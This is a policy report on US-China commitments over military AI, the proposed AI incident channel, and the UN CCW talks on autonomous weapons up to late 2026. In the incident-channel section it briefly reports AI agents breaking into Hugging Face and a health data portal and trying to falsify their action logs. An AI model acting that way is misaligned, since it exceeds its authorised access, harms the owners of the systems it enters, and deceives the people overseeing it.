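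Wider restrictions would hurt both countries more. McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, estimates in *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. He also warns that China would have less to lose from invading Taiwan if it no longer depended on trade with the United States. This objection applies to cutting trade in general, and much less to restricting chips alone.

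American domestic politics may be a bigger obstacle. In November 2026 the Trump administration tightened its rules on overseas data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies. GZERO Media expects Congress to add further chip controls to the annual defence bill. If Congress writes those controls into law, a president will find it much harder to offer to lift them in exchange for Chinese restraint.

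## What have the United States and China agreed about military AI?

Chinese officials have raised American chip restrictions in AI talks since the first official round in 2024. The two countries' leaders have still made several commitments on military AI, but by early December 2026 they had not published a joint text on the subject. Each government normally issues its own account of a meeting, called a readout, and the American and Chinese readouts often differ.

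### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. According to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, they reached no concrete agreement on AI but committed to forming a working group. Fudan University in Shanghai similarly describes a consensus on starting talks between the governments. Press reports had predicted a pledge to keep AI out of autonomous weapons and the control of nuclear warheads. Biden and Xi also agreed to reopen military communication channels that China had closed in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan.

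American and Chinese officials held the AI talks in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. In separate statements afterwards, the Americans said they had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions. The talks probably did not touch on decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

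American officials disagree about why the Chinese delegation showed so little interest. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. He also thinks the danger of losing control over AI seemed rather abstract to them, because China was focused on practical uses of AI rather than on building AI that could match people at every task. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China was uninterested in building such AI or unaware of the risks. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American research closely and that the heads of China's top laboratories complain of lacking compute.

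If Sullivan is right, a frightening enough model could change minds in Beijing. If Remler is right, Chinese negotiators may have been playing down the danger to win concessions on chips, and better evidence of the danger would not change their position much. Events in 2026 gave Sullivan's view some support.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi held their last meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Asia Financial reports that China's official summary also included the point about nuclear weapons.

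The official wording of the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but many descriptions make it sound broader. The *Los Angeles Times*, for example, writes that the two sides agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Suppose software reports that missiles are approaching, recommends retaliation and gives the president eight minutes to respond. If the president accepts the recommendation, a human has made the decision, as the statement requires, even though all the information behind it came from software.

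The United States had already promised more than the Lima statement did. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration said it would keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to at least some warning and analysis, which the Lima statement leaves out.

The Lima statement was therefore mainly a step for China, which had never made such a statement before, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024). It probably didn't change China's plans either. China's leaders control nuclear weapons very tightly and have traditionally kept most warheads apart from their missiles in peacetime. Because they were so cautious about their own generals, they had little reason to let a computer program decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

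Even so, the statement took a year of what CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) calls "grinding diplomacy". Beijing had long resisted talks on nuclear arms, and a brief official round in November 2023 had produced no results. Experts in the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University had helped prepare for the statement. They had reached a common understanding, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US China AI dialogue*, that humans must keep control of, and responsibility for, the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called the Lima statement "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI.

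Xi also criticised American export controls at the meeting. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the AI dialogue, but that they did not seem particularly interested.

### From Beijing to Washington

The Trump administration's attitude changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview, the model that found thousands of unknown software flaws, alarmed officials in both capitals. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, officials told the *Los Angeles Times* they were discussing an emergency channel for AI. But Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at another Washington think tank, said almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

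The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit does not mention AI, though it covers 200 Boeing aircraft, $17 billion a year in farm purchases and access for American beef. Beijing did confirm that the two countries would hold a dialogue on AI governance, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, also writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue. Xiao found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one.

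Shortly before Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. American officials there proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to War on the Rocks.

The two governments' texts on the result are nearly identical. The American version, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange "by November 2026". It also announces a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the same points but puts the exchange "in November". It also says the two armed forces will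 conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

The White House said both leaders would use the term "super intelligence", or SI, instead of artificial intelligence. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint, but continued to use "AI". The Chinese readout also stated that AI "must be kept under human control".

Neither text restricts what either country may build. After the summit, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States was ahead by a year or more and that he did not want to share the technology.

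It is unclear whether officials held a separate exchange in November. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took "next exchange" to mean the meeting Trump and Xi were already planning for that month in Shenzhen. If that reading is right, the exchange took place, and its published results are the two sides' statements about the Shenzhen meeting.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

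Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to China's readout, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump called for cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The readout describes one agreement, to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, but presents the sentence about AI as Xi's view of what the countries should do. It does not mention military AI, the September dialogue or the incident channel.

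On the American television channel CNBC the next day, Bessent described a more definite agreement. He gave three versions of it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*: humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

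Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what they would contain or when negotiators would write them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that the White House did not respond to a request for comment on the agreement before publication. The White House had not released a readout by 20 November either, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

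So the only evidence for a military agreement is the US government's account. Bessent may well have described the conversation accurately, since Xi had already endorsed human control of AI and of nuclear decisions. But China has not publicly confirmed the commitment Bessent described. If its armed forces later used AI in a way that seemed to break that commitment, Chinese officials could reply that they had only called for human control.

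The United States tightened its chip restrictions in the same week, issuing Commerce Department rules on 16 November to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The rules took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports, but the Chinese readout of the meeting does not mention chips. In Geneva two and a half years earlier, Chinese officials had let chips dominate a meeting about AI risk. Beijing may now be more willing to discuss AI risk and chips separately, although it could also have left chips out simply to make the summit look successful.

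### What the words allow

Suppose software selects 500 targets overnight and an officer approves the whole list in ten minutes, or 1.2 seconds per target. The approval satisfies all three of Bessent's versions because a human was involved. Whether it satisfies the Chinese wording depends on what "control" means. The officer could have rejected the list, which is a form of control. A stricter reading would require enough time and information to judge each target, but neither government has publicly endorsed that reading.

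The wordings give different answers in other cases.

| Case | A human is involved in any military decision AI makes | A human is involved in launching any major operation | AI remains under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves 500 machine-selected targets in ten minutes | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear |
| An officer launches 1,000 drones that choose their own targets | Unclear, since nobody approves each target | Allowed | Unclear, and may depend on whether the officer can recall them |
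| A ship's gun fires automatically at an incoming missile | Forbidden, unless switching the gun on counts as involvement | Allowed, unless one shot is a major operation | Probably allowed if the crew can switch the gun off |
| Software starts a large missile attack on its own | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Only the last case breaks the rule under every wording.

American warships have carried an automatic gun called Phalanx since 1980, because a sailor may not react quickly enough to stop a missile. Taken literally, Bessent's first version would require the US Navy to change how it uses Phalanx, and there is no sign that the navy plans to. He probably meant something closer to his third version, which is much easier to satisfy.

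"Major" could refer to the number of weapons, the number of deaths or the importance of the target, and an operation can be major by one measure but minor by another. An attack on an aircraft carrier with a single drone is a small operation, but it could start a large war. An army could also divide a campaign into hundreds of strikes and call each one minor. Cyberattacks are even harder to classify, because an attack on a power grid may cause enormous damage without anyone firing a weapon.

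"Involved" does not specify who has to take part, or when. The person could be a general who chose the targets, or a technician who switched on the system a month earlier. Bessent's third version also applies only to the launch of an operation, so software could then direct it for weeks without another human decision.

The term "super intelligence" (SI) is also ambiguous. It usually means AI far more capable than any person, but the White House uses it for AI in general, or at least for what the September fact sheet calls "the applicable emerging technologies". An agreement on SI might not cover the program that guides a cheap drone to a tank, which is AI but which few people would call superintelligent.

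Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan anticipated part of this in September, when he asked for a shared definition of "meaningful human control". A short definition could require a named officer to approve each target, spend a minimum time on each, and have the power to cancel the attack. Even that would quickly reveal disagreements between the two countries, and probably within each country's armed forces, that the phrase "human control" conceals.

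### Had either side planned to do it?

The Shenzhen understanding probably requires little change from either country, since there is no public sign that either intended to let software start a major operation by itself. A 2012 Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, required weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase is also vague, but it applies to individual weapons as well as to the launch of large operations.

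Both countries plan to use AI more in war, and the Shenzhen understanding does not obviously stop them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced the Autonomous Warfare Command seven weeks earlier. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI had gone from a supporting role to a key one on the battlefield, according to The Straits Times. The same report cites Lora Saalman of the Stockholm peace research institute, who found signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems. The Lima statement allows all of this as long as a human makes the final decision.

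When CNBC asked how the United States could limit military AI with China while trying to win the AI race, Bessent replied that the two were "very different". He said the understanding on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States had to stay ahead. He was reassuring an American audience, so he had a reason to play down how much the understanding would constrain the United States. If he was right, it doesn't require the United States to change its plans.

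The promise could matter more as weapons get faster, because commanders may then want to automate decisions they now expect to make themselves. An officer or lawyer who objected could cite the president's promise, though domestic law would give them much firmer support. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgment and accountability in American military AI, but Congress has not passed either.

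The table applies the three tests of an arms control agreement to each commitment. The Geneva talks are missing because they produced none.

| Commitment | Does it set a specific limit? | Can the other side check it? | Does anyone have to act differently? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, 2023, and Beijing, 2026: hold talks on AI | No | Yes, because each side knows whether the other attends | Slightly, since officials have to meet |
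| Lima, 2024: keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | In part, since it names the decision | No | Probably not |
| Washington, 2026: hold a dialogue and create an incident channel | No | In part, since a government would notice an unanswered message but might not notice a concealed incident | Yes, if they build the channel |
| Shenzhen, 2026, in Bessent's account: involve a human in major military operations | No, because the main terms are undefined | No | No sign of it so far |

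The commitments that sound most like arms control do worst on the last two tests. Officials would have to hire staff, collect reports and answer messages to make an incident channel work, though it sounds much less ambitious than a rule about who may start a war.

### Confidence-building rather than arms control

The political scientist Erica Lonergan argued in War on the Rocks on 6 November 2026, before the Shenzhen meeting, that the September measures counted as confidence-building rather than arms control. They would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and they had no means of verification or enforcement.

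Lonergan doubts that arms control for AI is within reach, partly because cheating would be hard to detect and the technology's military value is still uncertain. She is somewhat encouraged by the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set up a hotline despite their hostility. She also recognizes that a government can easily abandon a voluntary measure, and that diplomats may come to value the negotiation more than the security it was meant to provide. But departures from an established practice can be informative. If China had reported AI incidents for three years and then stopped, American officials would have a reason to look more closely.

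Her classification fits the September measures better than the Lima and Shenzhen statements. A confidence-building measure normally gives the other side information, such as a telephone number, a warning or a list of exercises. Bessent's account of Shenzhen includes a promise of restraint but no information that would help China believe it. The promise resembles a rule on the use of weapons, but it lacks the definitions that such a rule needs.

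Other experts hope for more from the dialogue. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants agreements that would probably place some constraints on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American AI. It also cites Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, who thinks the two governments could define red lines for AI in cyber operations and military escalation, though he does not expect arms control. Brookings considers both goals too ambitious for the next phase.

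After the September summit, McGuire said its limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could manage, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. In his view, the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side has much reason to stop.

### What the incident channel could do

An incident channel would be most useful when one country's AI does something that looks like an attack. VOA cites a Reuters report that, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

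If such an agent entered a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officers would see an intrusion from American computers and might have only minutes to interpret it. American officials could use the channel to say that a company had lost control of the agent, identify the computers it was using and explain how to shut it out. They could also promise to cut off its access at a stated time. If the intrusion stopped at that time, the Chinese officers would have some evidence that the Americans were trying to end it.

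Such a message would not prove innocence, because a government that had ordered the attack might send the same one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify the logs of their actions, so even honest officials might struggle to produce reliable records. Messages sent through the channel would be more convincing if both governments had already used it for small incidents and found each other's reports accurate.

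It could also help with mistaken intelligence, such as the false AI-generated report that nearly led to a war between the United States and China in the spring of 2026. An American official who doubted such a report could use the channel to ask Beijing what was happening. China might refuse to answer, or lie, and the question could reveal what American intelligence was watching, but in a serious enough crisis, asking would still be better than acting on an unchecked report.

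The channel can help much less with a deliberate attack, which Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes from an accident in AI research. A victim could use the channel to demand an explanation or warn of retaliation, but the attacker would already know what it had done.

### What it would need

Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government may not know about the incidents it is supposed to report. The deadlines would have to be short, because if a company has three days to tell its own government, the other country will probably have found the intrusion and decided how to respond before any message arrives.

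The two governments would then have to agree which incidents to report. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a Chinese university's website and damaged nothing would meet Triolo's test but not Chan's. Officials would get regular practice if the threshold were low, but they might overlook important reports among the trivial ones. With a high threshold, they would hardly use the channel before the first emergency.

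Someone must also be able to understand the messages. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. They would need to work at all hours and share a vocabulary with their counterparts. Sisson adds that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders.

The September texts do not specify which agency will run the channel, what counts as an incident, or whether the channel covers military AI. A civilian regulator might learn within hours that a company's AI agent had escaped but know nothing about a malfunctioning naval drone. Jiang has proposed a separate military hotline for AI because automated cyber exchanges could escalate before people had time to intervene. The planned memorandum between the two armed forces might provide such a link.

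Secrecy will limit what either side reports. A company explaining how its agent escaped might have to reveal weaknesses in its safeguards, and the victim might have to reveal weaknesses in its network. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods but would last only if the two sides protected sensitive information. A first message could give only the time, the systems affected and the steps needed to stop the damage. The technical explanation could follow later.

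A crisis channel also depends on both sides being willing to use it. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, even though the two ministries had had a telephone line since 2008. Washington saw the line as a way to manage a crisis, while Beijing used the refusal to show displeasure. An AI channel would be vulnerable to the same disagreement, especially if Chinese officials came to see it as a favour to Washington that they could withdraw.

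Regular meetings might reduce that risk. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides find them useful. The maritime talks have lasted, but with interruptions. China cancelled them in August 2022 over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the officers did not meet again until April 2024.

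## Why have the UN talks on autonomous weapons not produced a treaty?

The United States and China also take part in a much larger and slower negotiation among the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. Most parties now want a treaty. In November 2026 the parties agreed to keep working for two more years, without deciding whether the result would be binding.

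### How one state can stop a decision

The 1980 convention is a framework to which members add protocols on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, but members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new protocol. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) points out that any deal is therefore likely to be limited to what every member will accept.

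A state that dislikes a proposed protocol has reasons to object to it, even though it could let the others adopt it and then decline to join. Once most governments have condemned a weapon, a state that keeps it may struggle to sell it, and that state's allies may refuse to help use it.

Procedural decisions also require consensus. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, says some states have prevented substantial debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, blocking observers or insisting that a meeting be informal.

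The CCW's members last restricted a weapon about 30 years ago, when they banned blinding lasers in 1995 and tightened the rules on mines in 1996. A 2003 protocol deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

### Twelve years of talks

In 2013 CCW members called an informal meeting of experts "to discuss the questions related to emerging technologies", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The experts first met in May 2014. In December 2016 the members replaced these meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, which any member can attend. In 2019 they endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use these weapons.

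At the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021, many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty but failed to get agreement. Amnesty International UK blamed opposition from Russia and the United States in particular. Ministers from Austria and New Zealand called for a new international law, and some campaigners wanted to pursue one outside the CCW. Fortune (2021) reported a view that the failure might be the best opportunity in years because it gave supporters of a treaty a reason to stop waiting for consensus, but they continued with the Geneva talks.

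In 2023 CCW members asked the group to write down what an international instrument might contain. Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the work and kept a "rolling text" that he revised as delegations commented. The group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years, which is very little time to get 128 governments to accept every paragraph.

Support for a treaty grew during this period. In September 2025 Brazil read a statement for 42 states that were ready to negotiate from the rolling text. A year later the number had reached 76, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, more than half of its 128 members.

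### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September 2026. The official date of adoption is 4 September because In den Bosch had stopped the clock so that the session could finish on its scheduled last day.

In December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described an autonomous weapon as a single working system, made up of weapons and other technology, that can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. In a paper for the August session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called the later version of this definition essential because all the other provisions depend on it.

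According to the United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on the last afternoon that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of what it was designed for. A drone that can either wait for an operator's approval or attack by itself, depending on one setting, falls under the definition even if its army normally has it wait for approval. Delegations had considered definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them. A purpose-based definition, like the one in the protocol on blinding lasers, would have let a government exempt a weapon by describing it differently.

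The definition also depends on who chooses the target. Suppose an officer sees six tanks in a field and launches a missile that picks one of them. The officer has chosen the group, so the missile falls outside the definition. If the officer instead launches a drone to attack any tank it finds in a valley, the software decides which objects are tanks and which of them to hit, so the drone is covered.

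The report would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the body of law that protects civilians and limits suffering in war. For other systems, it would require enough control and human judgment to comply with that law. It also includes legal reviews, measures to reduce risk during a weapon's life, and provisions on responsibility and accountability.

The ICRC wants a treaty to go further and ban all autonomous weapons that directly target people. Humanitarian law allows armies to attack enemy soldiers, so the experts' prohibitions would probably cover a drone that targets soldiers only if it could not tell them from civilians.

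### How the text became weaker

The group's chair, In den Bosch, circulated a draft on 7 July and a revised one on 3 September, according to UNODA. *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026), a transcript of the 3 September meeting, records him explaining the changes. He had deleted one paragraph because some delegations would not accept the word "shall", which sounds like treaty language, and replacing it with "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had. Austria regretted the deletion and noted that the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

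Another paragraph of the July draft had required states to ensure that people understood a weapon's effects. In den Bosch's revision required only that people be able to understand them. Switzerland called the revised draft the minimum basis for moving forward, and Brazil warned that diluting it further would be untenable.

States kept weakening the text for another day and a half. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report no longer mentions design and development, ethics, or the predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability of weapons, and it refers only to humanitarian law, while earlier versions covered all international law. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on these changes. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the text and removed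 a requirement for a person to check targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement was one of the few that could have changed how an army operates.

Even the central phrase shifted. In March the rolling text called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", as Al-Monitor (2026) quotes it. By September, Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment", which leaves unclear whether the control has to be human.

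Türkiye joined the consensus only after recording its own interpretation of the report. It said the report creates no new legal obligations, the word "must" only restates duties each state already has, and the work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Under that interpretation, a government could endorse the whole report without changing any of its weapons. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* also describes the text as non-binding.

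### The Seventh Review Conference

Review conferences take place every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted the conference to set a one-year deadline.

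At a preparatory meeting in September, Russia had argued that humanitarian law already covers weapons that use AI and said it saw no convincing case for further restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia wanted each state to decide for itself how humans should control these weapons. It also wanted the expert group to "remain a forum for discussions" and said that taking the subject outside the CCW would be counterproductive. Austria replied, in effect, that more discussion would not resolve what the group had failed to resolve in its last week.

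The conference lost time from the first day. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that Russia objected to observers taking part, including the European Union and civil society organisations, so the members had to meet informally. The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН* adds that Russia accused the EU of politicising the talks. On Thursday Russia repeatedly demanded changes to the draft report, including to passages unrelated to autonomous weapons. On the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair because the conference had excluded several states that are not parties to the convention.

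News reports agree that Russia opposed a binding treaty but differ on which other countries did. An AFP report in Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents, with around 100 countries in favour. Khaama Press attributes the same account to Reuters. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the *Guardian*, reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye also resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement.

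Diplomats told the *Guardian* that Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates were seeking a text everyone could accept. Even so, the two countries had similar aims. The United States suggested allowing five years and noted that Trump and Xi had discussed human control that same week. France tried to build support for a compromise combining binding and non-binding provisions.

The *Guardian* counts China among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to consider one, but China's statement in September was more cautious and asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate". In a 2018 paper for the talks, China said it was worried about weapons that nobody can switch off once they have started and that can teach themselves to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army wants such a weapon, so a protocol using that definition would not restrict China's drone programmes.

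### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference ended before dawn on Saturday 21 November. The conference's president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" in the new mandate. The replacement is "develop" in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* and "elaborate" in English-language reports.

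The experts now have until 2028 to draw up an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. They will also recommend its legal form, which could be a binding protocol or something weaker.

The word "elaborate" in the 2023 mandate (United Nations, 2025) had already appeared in the 2021 mandate (United Nations, 2022).

| Year of mandate | What members asked the experts to do |
|---|---|
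| 2013 | "discuss the questions related to emerging technologies" |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument |

The task has become more specific each time, moving from questions to measures, then to the parts of an instrument, and finally to the instrument itself. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, therefore had some reason to call the outcome a "significant achievement". She admitted that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but insisted that one was still possible.

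Anews reports that the ICRC regretted that states had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons, complained that governments had decided to keep talking for a fourteenth year while the weapons were already causing atrocities.

The critics are right about the main obstacle, because the new mandate still requires consensus. If the experts draft a strong protocol by 2028, Russia can object to it, as it could in 2026. The two years will be useful mainly if some governments change their minds or if the draft is good enough for supporters to take to another forum.

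Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how members apply existing protocols, which was one of its main purposes. Nakamitsu said she was disappointed by this at a time of growing conflict and rising civilian casualties. Stop Killer Robots complained that the conference had shut civil society out of many discussions, which makes it harder to establish who weakened which provisions.

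### Votes at the General Assembly

A single state cannot block a decision at the UN General Assembly in New York, because the Assembly decides by vote. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on draft resolutions first. The resolutions are not binding, but the votes show where governments stand.

In November 2023 the First Committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The United States voted in favour, Russia voted against and China abstained.

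The American position then hardened. In 2025 the United States and Russia opposed two resolutions in the First Committee, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A broader resolution on AI in the military domain passed by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. A resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communication systems passed by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions.

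The vote on nuclear systems came a year after Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two positions are compatible because the leaders' statement applied only to that decision. The 44 abstentions suggest that support falls quickly once a text covers the most important weapons.

In October 2026, 163 of the UN's 193 members backed a First Committee resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument on autonomous weapons. Only 67 members are outside the CCW, so at least 96 of the states in favour were parties to it. By the campaign's count, a similar number spoke up for a treaty in Geneva a month later.

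However, a state can vote for a resolution and still oppose a treaty. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea all voted for the 2023 resolution, which called for urgent attention to the subject but did not commit them to a treaty. In Geneva three years later, all five argued against one, according to the *Guardian*.

### Voluntary declarations

The Biden administration preferred voluntary principles. It launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version with the first group of partner governments that November. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China or Russia.

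Under the declaration, armed forces should review new systems for compliance with the law, test them, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and make sure they can deactivate a system that behaves in an unintended way. A careful army would want to do most of this anyway. The November version dropped the February version's promise to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

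The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023, produced similar texts. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, the United States endorsed a more detailed text, but China did not.

Both stayed out at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding statement that emphasised human control, clear chains of command and risk assessment, according to BTW Media. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany and South Korea. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, an expert commission had given the summit more specific advice, urging governments to bar AI from ever authorising a nuclear strike and to set up a permanent dialogue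 on military AI.

The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but feared that a less scrupulous enemy would exploit them. Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* suggests that the American and Chinese refusals made other countries more hesitant. But Brekelmans's explanation fits a treaty better than it fits the A Coruña statement, which a government could sign while keeping every weapon it was developing. The American refusal probably reflects a broader dislike of limits. CIGI points to the promise in Trump's 2025 National Security Strategy that America will dominate autonomous weapons.

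### Leaving the consensus behind

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one without the states that object. Governments have done this twice after the CCW disappointed them.

In May 1996 CCW members tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 of them did. In 2006, after CCW members failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, Norway started a separate process. Governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008, fifteen months after the first meeting of that process. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch cited that kind of speed in November when she dismissed the American proposal of five years.

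Both treaties led their members to destroy weapons. States that joined the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. By the end of 2023, those that joined the cluster munition treaty had destroyed all the stocks they declared, nearly 1.5 million munitions.

The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan joined neither treaty. Supporters argue that a ban still affects such countries by making the weapon disreputable, and some evidence supports this. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016, partly for lack of foreign orders. The same year Saudi Arabia, also a non-member, said it would stop using British-made cluster bombs in Yemen after an outcry in Britain, which is a member. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, although the end of several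 wars and extensive mine clearance also contributed.

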